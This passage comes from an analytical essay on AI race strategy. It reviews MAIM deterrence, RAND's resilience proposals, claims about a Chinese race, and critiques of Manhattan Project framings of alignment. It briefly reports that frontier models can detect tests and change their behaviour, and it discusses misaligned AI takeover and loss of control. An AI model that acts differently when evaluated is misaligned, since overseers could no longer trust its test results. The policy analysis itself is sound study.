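A simple calculation, not taken from any of these authors, shows how much this matters. Suppose a state values superintelligence at V, the attempt costs C, and sabotage succeeds with probability q. If the only penalty is losing the project, the state gains from trying whenever (1 − q)V is greater than C. If V is 20 times C, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to deter it. If a state whose project is sabotaged also suffers a punishment as large as V, sabotage has to succeed only about 48 percent of the time. This is close to Abecassis's conclusion that MAIM would have to rely on threats against more than the project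 itself, which would greatly increase the danger of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined state. Each act of sabotage would show how seriously the rival took the matter, and a state that spent money protecting its project would have less for research. If it refused to negotiate and kept fortifying its data centres, others would know its intentions and could consider stronger measures. They doubt that any state would go ahead if it expected these consequences. Their reply is reasonable, but it is weaker than the claim in "Superintelligence Strategy" that states must assume rivals will disable such a project "before it nears completion". Mowshowitz questions what a few months of delay would achieve. That presumably depends on whether the two governments would use the time to negotiate.

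### Would anyone know when to act?

Abecassis argues that deterrence requires a red line that a state can describe and monitor, and that its rival must cross to get what it wants. He thinks a recursion is a poor choice because it comes late. It might also have no clear beginning, since AI already helps with AI research and its share of the work could grow a little with each new model. Even developers struggle to predict what a model will be able to do, and a foreign government would have to judge from outside.

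He also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state could not credibly threaten to sabotage activity it could not observe. MIRI would prefer much earlier red lines, based on advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power. These would be easier to monitor, but would also delay many of the benefits of AI that Hendrycks and colleagues hope to keep.

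Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This example shows that a vague threat can deter, but a blackout would be obvious to its victim, while a government watching a foreign laboratory automate its research might not know that anything had changed.

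### Would states attack a nuclear-armed rival?

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses Stuxnet as a precedent for sabotage, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The paper also mentions two attacks on larger powers that no one carried out. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Mowshowitz adds that North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting, correctly, that no one would go far enough to stop it.

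In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which states might go to war over AGI, and conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This fits poorly with MAIM, which relies mainly on the country that is behind to attack. It also weakens the argument in "The Manhattan Trap" that racing would provoke a war before the project was finished, though winning the race could still lead to a war to defend the monopoly.

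A country that attacked would have to consider the response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and they might also doubt that dominance was coming. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND in effect replies that a mistaken fear of such a strike could still cause a war, because leaders act on what they believe.

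Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) that this leaves advisers with a difficult choice. He thinks most people would want policymakers to know how powerful AI may become. MAIM also requires both sides to know this, but on RAND's analysis that knowledge could make an attack more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. They add that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on foreign AI and prepare cyberattacks. That makes the milder forms of sabotage believable, but critics expect these forms to achieve the least.

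In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. On his definitions, the chance of a six-month delay is therefore about 42 percent, and the chance that the United States also backs down is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgements, and the two 60 percent estimates are linked, because China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

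### Living with the race: RAND's alternatives

Even a credible threat of sabotage could make the world more dangerous. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the warning he made with Rehman and Mueller of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may misread what it sees. He says MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by keeping both sides permanently ready to strike first. Nuclear peace came from each side's confidence that its weapons would survive a first strike.

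Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a good answer if MAIM is a prediction about how states will behave, but it is less convincing as a defence of MAIM as a policy, because governments would be choosing to leave their data centres exposed when they could protect them. A stalemate could also prolong the ambiguous period before AGI, which Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection is the most dangerous one. She argues that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagrees in the next chapter, because speed leads developers to cut corners on safety.

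Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could take control. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each continues its own progress and makes its infrastructure harder to destroy. He says neither government yet sees decisive defeat approaching.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026), from RAND, develops a similar idea. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attack and prepare defences against whatever military capabilities its rivals developed with AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A rival would then have less to gain from striking first, and American leaders would keep more options however AGI turned out.

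Frelinger and Mueller's position on data centres is nearly the opposite of MAIM. They want the American AI industry to survive an attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable so that no state can safely make a bid for dominance. The choice depends largely on how suddenly a decisive advantage could appear. If progress is gradual, countermeasures have time to work and there is little reason to threaten war over a rival's research. If recursive AI improvement could put one country far ahead within months, resilience would protect that country's project too, and its rivals would lose their best chance to stop it. Better-protected data centres would also do little to prevent a loss of control, since the work inside them would continue at the same speed.

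## Objections from AI safety writers and scholars of the race story

MAIM and RAND's alternatives to it treat rivalry over AGI as a fact that governments have to manage. Other critics, mostly AI safety writers, philosophers and scholars of international relations, think people who announce a race help create one. They also doubt that China is racing, or that winning would make a country safer.

### Does calling for a race help to start one?

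In international relations scholarship, securitisation is the process by which speakers get an issue treated as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. The size of the danger does not decide which issues get this treatment. In most rich countries road accidents kill far more people than terrorists do, but governments adopted mass surveillance and detention without trial in response to terrorism.

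In his 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten issues that people have presented as threats to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, global warming and AI. He found that the great powers tended to fail to address such a threat when they came to see it as a matter of national survival rather than human survival. After 1945, for example, plans for international control of atomic energy collapsed because the United States and the Soviet Union worried more about losing an arms race than about the bomb itself. Governments did better on the ozone hole and, in part, on biological weapons and nuclear proliferation.

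AI safety writers who apply this theory to *Situational Awareness* say that Aschenbrenner presents China as the threat and the United States and its allies as what needs protecting. His essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times, though this is weak evidence because he also takes loss of control seriously. A stronger objection is to his plan to use part of a "healthy lead" for safety. Officials would give a national project its money and powers because they believed the country's survival depended on winning, and they would have to set that belief aside to slow down when the stakes were highest. The original Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

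*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly objects that a country that races gives its rival a reason to race and persuades it that mutual restraint is impossible. The paper's case depends heavily on this effect. After adjusting the payoffs for the dangers of racing, it gives a state 3 if its rival holds back, whether or not the state races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On these figures, though, a state never does worse by racing, so it has a reason to hold back only if its restraint makes the rival's restraint more likely.

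Aschenbrenner presented the state project mainly as a forecast. In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, the blogger Tabarrok (2024) accepts most of Aschenbrenner's premises but argues that the forecast does not follow from them. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet no government ever ran a Manhattan Project for it. Governments usually buy from an open industrial base and keep only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls almost the whole supply chain. Tabarrok thinks AGI may be more like electricity, an input that the armed forces would combine with their own secret data and tools.

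Commenters on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replied that AI does have a choke point, because only a few organisations can afford the largest clusters of advanced chips. One added that the government could take control without a Manhattan Project, for instance by offering to help a company with security in return for a say in its decisions. The US government's contracts with AI companies have so far been closer to what Tabarrok described than to what Aschenbrenner did.

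The best reply to the securitisation argument is that American officials saw AI as a security matter long before Aschenbrenner wrote. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned about China's progress and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the commission's influence on policy and appointments. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Washington's early concern about misuse of AI in general soon narrowed to the fear that China would reach AGI first, and the October 2022 export controls followed. Aschenbrenner therefore gave a new argument to people who were already worried. But this history also shows a small group of insiders changing how a government defines a problem, which is what the critics fear.

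### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the commission's report and published his findings the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommends an American programme. Lovely also looked at China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and found that its target of an industry worth 1 trillion yuan was only slightly above what market analysts were forecasting anyway.

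Lovely compares Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks said the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans dozens. He says the commission gave no evidence that China is racing, but he does not claim that it isn't.

In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, the essayist Gwern relayed a report from Steve Hsu, who had long warned about Chinese technology. Hsu had talked to investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024 and found no interest in an AI arms race. The people he spoke to expected to copy any American breakthrough within a few years and sell it more cheaply. This account is second-hand and two years old, but it describes a plausible strategy besides racing and restraint, in which a country plans to follow and has no need to hurry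 until another succeeds.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concludes in *The most dangerous fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He found no support for the story in China's public statements or in public evidence about its investment.

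*When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, treats technology companies as power brokers in the rivalry. Rendall and colleagues cite it when they say that much of the lobbying comes from the industry. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. An interested party can still be right, and Lovely similarly warns that China's leaders have reasons to sound more cooperative than they are.

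Evidence that China is racing has grown since 2024. In September 2025 the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, and in October NBC News reported that people in China were starting to talk about the subject. Rendall and colleagues note the NBC report but still judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing".

A company's roadmap is weak evidence of what a government intends. But companies do most of the racing in the United States too, and if only a state programme counted as racing, neither country would be racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accepted that conclusion in 2025, noting that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing the weights of many leading models.

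Computing power is a firmer measure of what China can do. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. Aschenbrenner had expected electricity to be a tighter constraint than chips.

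The estimate compares two sites and does not give either country's total. It also leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have used in data centres abroad, although a US rule has required licences for much of this use since 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Nor does the estimate show what Beijing wants, because a government that was desperate to race but could not get the chips might have data centres much like those of a government that was not trying.

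If Rendall and colleagues are right, China had still not joined an AGI race almost two years after the commission called for one in November 2024. This weakens the argument that calling for a race starts one. Beijing may have ignored the call because it doubts that AGI is near, in which case the critics' warning could still come true. But critics cannot yet point to a Chinese programme that American rhetoric produced.

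### Does a lead buy safety?

The space race ended when astronauts walked on the Moon, but an article in Lawfare objects that AI has no such finish line. This objection also applies to *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), which supports a national AGI project but would model it on the Apollo programme because that involved the whole of society. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive military advantage would count as a finish line, but they doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain such an advantage.

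Their reason is that a decisive advantage may depend on how far ahead the leader is. A country with today's AI might be helpless against a rival with a much later generation, but a country only one generation behind might not be. Followers can also catch up cheaply by training their models on a leader's outputs or by stealing its weights. Most observers put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop a determined state.

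A fast intelligence explosion could put the leader far ahead before anyone caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a government that lost control of its AI in the process would have no advantage to use. They admit that these arguments are not conclusive.

Even a large lead would help only if the leader could use the extra time to make AI safe. In his June 2024 response to Aschenbrenner, Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that it could. He agreed that superintelligence might be close, but thought the chances of controlling it were so poor that whoever built it first would probably get everyone killed.

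Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case does not depend on such pessimism. Besides a takeover by misaligned AI, they list misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that each follow instructions. A leader that solved alignment would still face the other four. These require legislation, public debate and agreements with rivals, which a faster laboratory does little to speed up. The secrecy of a race also makes public debate harder.

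They also borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their systems stay within the range the developers know how to handle. Tests can show that a system is about to leave that range, but this helps only if the developers can stop, and a race makes stopping harder. Much AI safety research consists of such tests, so racing reduces the value of the research that is supposed to make racing safe.

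Speed harms safety more directly by giving researchers less time to work with each generation of systems. If a race doubles the pace of development, so that a generation lasts six months instead of a year, a developer would need to do twice as much safety work per month to do the same amount on each generation.

Supporters of racing reply that researchers learn most about alignment from powerful systems, and that those systems can do some of the alignment research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher to do this. If AI did most of the research, a developer might be able to double its safety effort. But a developer in a close race would also have good reasons to use that AI labour for something else.

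Gwern asks supporters of a race what they would do after winning. If the United States got AGI a year before China, and China then started a crash programme, American leaders could try to sabotage the programme, bomb it, buy China off or simply enjoy a year of growth. Gwern doubts that the year would be worth much if they weren't willing to sabotage or bomb the programme.

Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a settlement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first, that Washington could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses, and that Washington would care about safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

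Events in late 2026 test part of this. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He opposes a general pause but proposed laws that would let the government block risky training runs and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

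The delay gives Aschenbrenner some support, since Anthropic, a leading company, gave up time for safety and said that no incident had prompted it. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic was also using its lead over other companies, whereas Aschenbrenner meant the national lead over China.

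One of the two main objections to pacing is that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" in this sense, according to Axios. The objection has some merit, because large companies can more easily afford testing and reviews, and a rule that makes every leading company wait puts each of them at less of a disadvantage than waiting alone. But the plan is aimed at frontier developers, so a small newcomer would have little to comply with until it caught up.

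The other objection is that slowing down helps China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report. If Epoch's comparison is at all representative, the United States would lose little of its lead by delaying a few weeks or months. It would lose more if Chinese spies could steal the finished model, but in that case a faster American programme would help China too. If the United States cannot delay six weeks with its present advantage in chips, it is hard to say how large a lead would ever let it slow down.

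### Can a crash programme solve alignment?

Some writers want a project modelled on the Manhattan Project but aimed at AI safety. Samuel Hammond made an early call for one in May 2023, in Politico and in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). *A+AI* (2024) proposes a crash programme under international control with thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of researchers. The original project had about 40,500 workers at its peak, not counting construction. *A+AI* mentions the objection that ten thousand researchers would have ten thousand ideas of what AI safety means, and suggests starting with a smaller group.

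That objection is close to the one in Friederich and Dung (2026), *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*. They argue that talk of "solving" alignment often relies on one or more of five assumptions, any of which may be false:

- Alignment is binary, so that a system either has it or lacks it.
- It is a natural kind, a single real property and not a label for several different ones.
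- It is mainly a technical and scientific problem.
- People can realistically achieve it.
- Researchers can define it clearly enough to measure.

The atomic bomb met all of these conditions well enough. The physicists knew what they were trying to make, and the test in July 1945 showed that they had made it. An equivalent test for alignment is hard to imagine. Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A system that passed might also not stay aligned once it had to compete with others. Rendall and colleagues also worry that apparent success would make governments complacent, much as decades without a nuclear war have.

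Friederich and Dung conclude that the framing may push societies towards developing AI faster than is responsible. A government that sees alignment as a job with an end can fund it, set a deadline and go ahead with AI development once somebody reports that the job is done. More successful alignment work also makes AI more useful to anyone who wants to misuse it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that reducing the risk of takeover could increase the risk of misuse.

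One reply is that people can define success without treating alignment as a single property. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* defines it by results, including the ability to get a significant share of the benefits of superintelligence from superintelligent agents. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* takes the opposite view and compares alignment to geopolitical stability or a happy marriage, which people have to keep working at. A commenter answered that a system that could reliably do that work would itself be the solution. That seems right as a matter of terminology, but someone would still have to establish that the system was reliable.

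Friederich and Dung's argument is not a reason to spend less on alignment, because a large programme could do a lot of good without ever finishing. Such a programme also would not need the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its weapons. Friederich and Dung's argument is a stronger objection to the idea of a healthy lead. Nobody can say whether Aschenbrenner's six months would be enough if we don't know how much work alignment needs or how to tell when it is done.
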